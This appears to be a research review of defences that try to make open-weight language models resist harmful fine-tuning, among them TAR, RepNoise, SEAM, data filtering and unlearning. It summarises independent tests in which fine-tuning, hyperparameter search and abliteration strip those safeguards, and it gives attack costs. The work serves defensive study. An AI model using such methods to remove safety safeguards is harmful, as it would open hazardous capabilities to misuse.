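Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but not to withstand changes to its weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models to do both. Their methods often do well in the papers that introduce them and much worse when other teams test them. In most independent tests, the methods have at best slowed harmful fine-tuning, and the strongest protection has usually come with a large loss of general ability.

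### Two ways to make an attack fail

An attacker needs the tampered model to be both willing to help and competent, so a defender can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, by which of the two they target. Most try to keep harmful behaviour hard to relearn, an approach the paper calls anchoring. The other three aim for self-destruction, in which the model loses its general abilities when someone trains it on harmful examples.

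Self-destruction resembles a phone that erases itself after too many wrong passcodes, except that an attacker who ruins one copy of a model can go back to the original file and try again with different settings. Self-destruction therefore has to work against every kind of training an attacker might try.

### Four kinds of defence

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does at some task. Most tamper-resistant training adds something to the loss that developers already use for safety fine-tuning. If θ stands for all the weights, that ordinary loss is:

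L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

The safety loss, L_s, is the model's error in predicting refusals of harmful requests. The capability loss, L_c, is its error on ordinary tasks. An attacker cares about the harmful loss, L_h, which is the model's error in predicting harmful answers. The lower L_h is, the more readily the model gives such answers. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for extending the ordinary loss.

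One template makes refusals survive small disturbances:

L₁(θ) = max_(δ in Δ) L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances that the defender considers, and "max" selects the most damaging one. λ sets how much the extra capability term counts. A method called Vaccine follows this template but disturbs the model's internal activity, instead of its weights, while the model learns to refuse. The protection covers only disturbances like those in Δ, and someone who keeps training the model can push it further than that.

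Another template tries to remove the information that harmful answers depend on:

L₂(θ) = L_align(θ) − β × L_h(θ) + α × R_purge(θ; D_h)

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss, and α and β set the strength of each term. D_h is a set of harmful examples, and R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the model's internal activity as it processes them. RepNoise, short for representation noising, pushes that activity towards random noise. It acts on the patterns that exist before release and cannot stop later training from forming new ones.

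Defenders can also rehearse the attack:

L₃(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning, θ′ is the set of weights it produces, and R is a penalty for behavior the defender doesn't want from a model with those weights. TAR is a form of anchoring because its penalty is high if the model shows the harmful ability after the simulated attack. CTRAP is a form of self-destruction because its penalty is high unless the model responds to ordinary conversation with a fixed error message after the attack.

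The remaining template ties harmful progress to a loss of ability without simulating an attack:

L₄(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when getting better at D_h means getting worse at D_c. A method called SEAM does this with gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. SEAM's coupling term is the cosine similarity of the harmful gradient g_h and the capability gradient g_c:

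L_couple = (g_h · g_c) / (|g_h| × |g_c|)

This ranges from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they are exactly opposed. An attacker lowers the harmful loss by changing the weights by −η × g_h, where η is a small positive number. This changes the capability loss by about −η × (g_h · g_c), so the capability loss rises if the gradients are opposed. If they are exactly opposed, both have length 1, and η is 0.1, the harmful loss falls by about 0.1 and the capability loss rises by about 0.1. But gradients change as the weights move, so they may no longer be opposed after many such steps.

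SDD, another self-destructive method, trains the model on examples that pair harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers. The hope is that undoing this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The classification is rough. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the first formula in their tables but discuss it under the third in their text. They also say that every defence includes a capability term, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that SEAM has no explicit capability term and preserves ability by training on refusals. These small inconsistencies don't affect the main criticism, which is that every formula contains a limited stand-in for the attacker and nothing enforces the formula once somebody else controls the training.

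### TAR, step by step

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is one of the most closely examined of these methods. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it to suppress weapons-related knowledge and to strengthen refusals.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. For weapons knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random values. Training then runs in rounds, and the weapons experiments used 750.

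In each round, the training software simulates an attack on the current weights by fine-tuning them for 64 steps. (A step is one update to the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.) It measures how much of the unwanted ability the attacked version has and calculates how to change the pre-attack weights so that the attack would achieve less. It does this for several attacks and averages the results. It also calculates what change would keep the model good at harmless text, then applies both changes to the pre-attack weights.

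Over many rounds, this amounts to finding the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

E means the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when an attack has worked, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The second part is:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

L_LM is the model's error in predicting harmless text, and h(θ) is its internal activity as it reads that text. θ₀ is the set of weights just after the developer added the ordinary safeguard. The last term is the squared distance between h(θ₀) and h(θ), so it penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

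Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of a 64-step attack would require tracing their effect through every step. To avoid this, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, works out the correction that the attacked weights need, and applies it to the original weights.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising the attacked model's entropy than by the more obvious choice of maximising its error on hazardous text. When they maximised error, it rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell back, so an attacker only had to continue. Entropy is highest when a model rates every possible next token as equally likely, and training to maximise it eventually made the simulated attacks fail from start to finish.

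### What the original tests found

To test TAR on weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model with up to 26 versions of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on related science and computing. Guessing would get 25% of them right.

| Subject | Hazardous questions correct, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
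|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results are impressive compared with those of earlier methods. The best known earlier method also lowered the biosecurity score, to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it to 64.9%. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

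However, averaging results across attacks overstates how well a defence works, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. That is a serious gap, since removing safeguards with LoRA costs so little.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Averaged across five kinds of attack, the defended model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of tests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR training also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

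The RepNoise paper had made a stronger claim about refusals. It reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that training with larger adjustments to the weights could break the defence.

### How the claims held up

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both methods using models that the methods' developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand.

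For RepNoise, they reused the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples. They ran each attack five times, each with a different random order. The published results fell within the range of these runs, so the original team had not reported anything false. But in two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

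An attacker can repeat a run with a different shuffle. If each shuffle has a one-in-three chance of breaking the defence, five shuffles have an 87% chance of breaking it at least once. The formula for many independent attackers therefore also applies to one attacker who tries repeatedly.

TAR failed in the same way when Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks from its original evaluation with different random choices. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests against 28 attacks. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

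Other small changes also altered the results for the two defences. These included running the same attack with different software, slightly changing the training settings, and rewording the template for the test questions. A new template cannot add knowledge to a model, so any knowledge that appears after rewording must already have been there. Qi and colleagues conclude that methods claimed to remove information often leave it in a form that is easy to recover.

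They still accept that these defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but they recommend making narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

If tamper resistance had a similar rating, it would currently be low. Casper and colleagues observe that papers introducing defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result they knew of from testers who had not built the defence was resistance to several hundred steps. Ordinary safety fine-tuning and attempts to make models forget can usually be undone within dozens of steps, so the improvement is perhaps tenfold. Methods that last longer tend to badly damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

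### A search across 21 models

Qi and colleagues examined two defences in depth. Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range of models and defences against an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best result. Their 21 models had up to 8 billion weights each and included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the teams that built the defences.

They tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Six used harmful material in different ways, and one changed the model's internal activity as it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings, which made about 7,500 trials in all. The researchers kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth.

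None of the five defences appears to have held, since every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker would not have needed to find the best method, because ordinary harmful fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, averaged 0.81 to 0.82 across the 21 models, while the most effective attack averaged 0.84.

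TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst-case score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. But its accuracy on the general test, MMLU-Pro, was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The rule about general ability compares each attacked model with its own starting point, so this initial damage does not count against TAR.

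Ordinary training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its base model, with an average score of 0.76 against 0.84. Llama 3 chat models ended up more harmful than their base models, especially at the smallest size. They refused about as often as the base models after tampering, but gave better answers to harmful requests because they were better at helping people.

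Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on the two chat models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The other two defences cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

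These defences used the settings from their original papers, which may not suit other models, so the researchers searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR. The score was still at least 0.82 in every case after full-strength harmful fine-tuning.

Saad Hossain, who led the study, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" a published model's safety. That is a fair conclusion for small models trained to refuse, which his team mainly tested.

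The evidence on larger models is preliminary. With 30 trials of harmful fine-tuning on 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the smaller Llama model scored 0.83. In a different attack, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89. None of these models had a special defence, so the results don't show whether a method like TAR works better or worse on a large model.

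### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Searching for good settings takes some effort. Zloczower and colleagues tested a simpler method, running the same attack for longer. An attacker, who acts after the defender, can always do this.

The researchers built six defences into each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Three of the defences (Vaccine, VAA and an adapted method for making models forget) try to make refusals withstand disturbances. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack during training, and SDD is designed to make a model lose ability as it is trained to be harmful. The researchers attacked every defended model at three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran 12 attacks on undefended models for comparison.

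Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, the researchers measured harmfulness on 1,000 new requests with the StrongREJECT scale, and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, but rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some models hardly changed. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

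Some attacks also made the model more accurate. When Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence was attacked, its harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its accuracy on the general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. The defence had presumably suppressed some ability that further training restored.

In other runs, the attack also made the model less accurate in general. The harmfulness score of CTRAP on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but its general accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a relative loss of about 13%. Hossain and colleagues would not have counted that as a success, although they used a different test. VAA on Qwen3 lost far more accuracy, falling from 45.5% to 25.5%, and its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before dropping to 0.241, so an attacker would have little use for that model.

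The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA emphasises the examples that a model is most likely to forget during safety training. At every learning rate, the defended Zephyr's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 for the whole attack. But the defence had lowered general accuracy by more than a third before the attack began, from 66.4% in the undefended model to 42.5%. VAA failed to keep harmfulness low on the other models. It may have worked on Zephyr partly because it left less ability for an attacker to exploit.

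The study has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The researchers ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate only once, and Qi and colleagues had shown how much results can vary between runs. They used one set of harmful examples and tested six of the 15 defences, leaving out TAR and RepNoise. They also used the 600 general questions to choose settings for four of the defences, so those questions were not an independent test. The attack lasted only three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might fail in a longer one.

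Most of these limits make the individual scores less certain, but they give no reason to think the defences work. The researchers used a standard attack that they did not tailor to any defence, and a real attacker could change the data, method and settings as well as the length of the attack.

### Changes other than fine-tuning

Nearly all of these defences are designed to resist attackers who use fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that require no further training, one of which was abliteration. Before the attacks, the defended models generally gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and set of requests.

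The highest figures overstate how often a single altered model would answer, because Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 altered versions answered the request. When they chose one version in advance, the SEAM model answered 58% of requests in one test and 84% in another, while the TAR model answered 6% and 30%. TAR therefore offered some protection against an attack that its designers had not considered. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

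These defences make refusal harder to train away, but they can fail because they leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the attacks simulated during training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), repeatedly applies a simulated edit and adjusts the weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful answers. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both alone and with TAR.

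| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduced the success of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but the attacked model still gave harmful answers to between two-fifths and two-thirds of requests. ART alone also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from zero. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a starting point and say that no defence they tested solved the problem.

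A defender can keep training the model against new attacks, and Casper and colleagues suggest that a more varied set might produce more general resistance. But an attacker needs only one method that the defender left out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues for the same reason that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. Someone running a model on their own machine may be able to manipulate its prompts or internal activity without changing the weights, for much less than training it would cost.

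### What delay is worth

If tamper-resistant training only delays an attacker, its value depends on how long the delay lasts and how much the extra computing costs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200 in computing, or two cents a step. At that price, a defence that lasts 500 steps adds about $10 to the attacker's bill. If the attacker has to try 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, it adds about $400.

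The delay in time is just as short. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended models, so some of the defences hardly delayed the attack. Any delay also affects only the first person to succeed.

The delay might be more expensive to overcome on larger models. If each step cost a hundred times as much, 500 steps would cost $1,000, which is close to the reported price of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3. But according to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size. The defence could be much stronger on the models that matter most if that number grows with size, but if it shrinks, the higher price of each step may not help.

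A defence would cause a worthwhile delay if, for example, it forced attackers to use 1% as much computing as OpenAI used to pretrain gpt-oss-120b. That would be 21,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $84,000 at $4 an hour. It would deter nearly all the hobbyists who now publish altered models, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. No independent test has found a post-training defence anywhere near that strong.

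Even a modest delay is useful when people aren't trying to remove the safeguards. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a defence called CRL didn't help against malicious attacks, but it reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. They also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. This resembles a business training on a dataset with a few bad examples, or a customer slipping some past a company that sells fine-tuning. With tuned settings, the Booster defence cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

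Developers who want to claim such benefits need to report how resistance changes during an attack. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single number for comparing models. A curve of these measurements would show a business how much ordinary training a model can take before its refusals weaken, and how soon a determined attacker could get past them.

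Delaying attackers helps least when they can choose another model. The version of TAR that Hossain and colleagues tested had lost more than half of its accuracy on general questions, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct was still available to download. Attackers had no reason to attack the defended version because the original was both easier to alter and more capable.

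## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training last longer?

Safety fine-tuning and most of the defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model. If the developer keeps a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text, the model learns little about it. An attacker can still remove the model's refusals for a few dollars, but then has to train it on the subject too.

A model trained to refuse declines to answer, while a model that lacks the knowledge may try to answer and get it wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One of their models answered a health question with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

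### Filtering biology out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text on the subject from some models' training data.

Their pretraining collection held about 410 million documents, so the filter had to use little computing power per document. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous subjects, then searched every document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The rest could go to a small classifier, a model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to be hazardous. The researchers removed any document that scored above a threshold.

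In one test, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier returns many of the harmless ones to the training text. Building both stages and running them on all the training text took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model.

The strictest version did not use the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Another version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, which covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. A third version used it throughout training.

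O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions like those in the TAR tests. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare the options.

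| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the 25% expected from guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so they kept about half of its advantage. Some of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests instead of knowledge of biology. Filtering barely reduced general ability, and two of the three filtered models had higher averages than the unfiltered one.

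However, the unfiltered model had learned fairly little. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. A filter for a model like that would have to keep out much more knowledge.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance. They report that this was a more than tenfold improvement over post-training defences. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much training would fully restore the knowledge.

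Here too, the team that built the defence tested it, and such evidence failed to hold up for TAR and RepNoise. The team ran only four fine-tuning attacks on each model, far fewer than Hossain and colleagues did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack could do better, and they have published the models, so other teams can look for one.

Directly manipulating the filtered models' internal activity already worked fairly well as an attack. It markedly improved their performance on the multiple-choice questions, though not when they rated each answer separately. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, made the filtered models more resistant to this attack.

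Filtering had a clearer advantage against accidental damage. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, whereas circuit breaking on its own quickly stopped working under the same training. A business that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

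Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, which is much cheaper than filtering the data and training a new model. A common method, RMU, randomises the model's internal activity on hazardous text, as TAR's first stage does. A little fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen even when unlearning appears perfect. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until their predictions were almost identical and the bilingual model, judging by its output, had forgotten Korean.

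The researchers then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models had behaved almost identically beforehand, so the difference must have been in their weights. The bilingual model had stopped showing that it knew Korean but still had much of what it needed to use the language. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

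In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that fine-tuning can bring an ability back after ordinary unlearning because text on the forbidden subject can still produce gradients through the model's internal pathways.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to make the relevant units unresponsive to fine-tuning. In a common type of unit, the output is max(0, x), where x is the unit's input. If x is −3, the output is 0, and it's still 0 if training moves x to −2.9. The gradient through that unit is therefore zero, so fine-tuning gets no signal from it about how to change x. Li and colleagues report stronger resistance than earlier unlearning methods on several families of models. But they ran these tests on their own method, and an attacker who finds a way to make x positive would make the unit responsive again.

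### Starting with fresh weights

The Korean experiment also points to a way of making unlearning last. A developer can make one model unlearn a subject, then train a new network to copy that model, which is called distillation. The copy learns what the first model still does but doesn't inherit the weights that held the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, and the copies relearned the subject much more slowly than the models they had copied.

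Training a new network costs a great deal, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × β × N

Here θ_old is the set of weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its noise value is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. The developer then trains the damaged network to copy the undamaged model. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair takes more compute.

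At its strongest setting, this method produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those figures come from small experiments on language and arithmetic, but Lee and colleagues report that the method also strengthened unlearning on a test of weapons-related knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

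Another approach is to decide in advance where a model will store a subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of other articles, the researchers switched those weights off, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

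They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. It took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also took 92 million after the reserved weights were removed.

Biology had made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring the subject took about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, compared with a tenth after unlearning. At least in this small model, the attacker was teaching the subject almost from the beginning.

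The main advantage over filtering is that labelling mistakes matter less. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly those weights. A developer can also keep the complete version for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and publish only the reduced one. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

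### Filtering words, and training against a subject

A filter that removes whole documents also loses useful text. For example, an article about a hydroponic farm may mention *E. coli* only once. Rathi and Radford therefore hid individual tokens and kept the rest of the document. They compared the two methods in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

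slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to match it on medicine

For the largest model, removing documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens produced one of more than 7,000 times. The model trained with tokens removed was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

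The relearning results are less impressive. For the largest model, restoring medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, though it took 13 times as many after token removal. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed fell as a share of the original training for both filtering and unlearning, but faster for unlearning.

The factor of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold gap found by Shilov and colleagues, or with the claim of more than tenfold in *Deep Ignorance*. The three teams removed different subjects, and *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking instead of RMU. It also judged success by quiz scores, while the other two studies measured how well a model predicted text. Any single multiple for the benefit of filtering is therefore unreliable, although filtering did better in all three studies.

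In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical text out of the pretraining data and also regularly interrupt normal training to make the model worse at predicting such text. To make a model of 1 billion weights match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many training tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also makes the model lose some of the knowledge it is supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

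| Study | Weights in model | Subject removed | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Models still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 13 million tokens after unlearning, 85–92 million after filtering, 92 million after removing reserved weights |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, 13 times after token removal |
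| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

None of the later studies used a model as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which is far smaller than the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models may need more accurate filters, because such models can learn from a few documents that the filters miss. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests the opposite. Only experiments on much larger models can resolve the disagreement.

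### What it costs to put knowledge back

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at the $4 per chip-hour assumed for earlier estimates. If the 17 hours covers a single run of 10,000 steps, an attack of 3,000 steps would take about five hours and cost about $41.

Casper and colleagues are right that thousands of steps can cost only tens of dollars, but on two chips they take hours rather than minutes. If 20 chips split the work with no loss of efficiency, 3,000 steps would take half an hour and cost the same. Either way, almost anyone with the skill to run the attack can afford the computing. On a model with 70 billion weights, the full attack would cost roughly ten times as much, or about $1,400, if the same amount of text were enough.

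Training steps are a poor unit for comparing how long defences last because they vary in size. Each step in *Deep Ignorance* covered about 30,000 tokens, while each step in Shilov and colleagues' experiment covered 260,000 tokens of biology alone. A defence that lasts 350 large steps may have withstood more training than one that lasts 2,000 small steps.

Attackers may find text harder to get than computing power, because restoring knowledge takes far more text than the hundred or so examples that undo refusals. In their attack, O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 scientific papers. They note that its makers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts.

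That estimate could be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions and for material on other subjects, such as cybersecurity. It could also be too low, because the collection was designed to be fairly harmless and the details that matter most to a weapon-maker may be much harder to find. Someone who can select the right texts and recognise errors in them may already have much of the expertise they want from the model.

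Collecting the data is therefore probably a real obstacle for a hobbyist who now removes refusals with a free tool. It is a weaker obstacle for a well-funded group, which could then share its data or the retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort put into a dataset and the damage it can do is not well understood.

### What a filter cannot keep out

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

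The researchers note that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But planning a project from dozens of papers is harder than reading an abstract. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this on large models. If models do follow this pattern, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than one trained on the dangerous material.

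Filtering is also much less effective against dispositions, such as a willingness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models that another team had trained, each with 1.7 billion weights, one on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers.

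The researchers suggest that technical facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Rudeness and compliance require no special facts, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere. Filtering may therefore help against biological weapons but do little to stop a model from writing threatening letters or fraudulent emails.

A developer still needs refusals for those requests, and some ways of filtering training data make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

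Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer has to understand a flaw to repair it, so filtering out such material could make a model worse at writing secure software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. This gap is serious because the danger Anthropic reported in GLM-5.3 was its ability to build cyberattacks.

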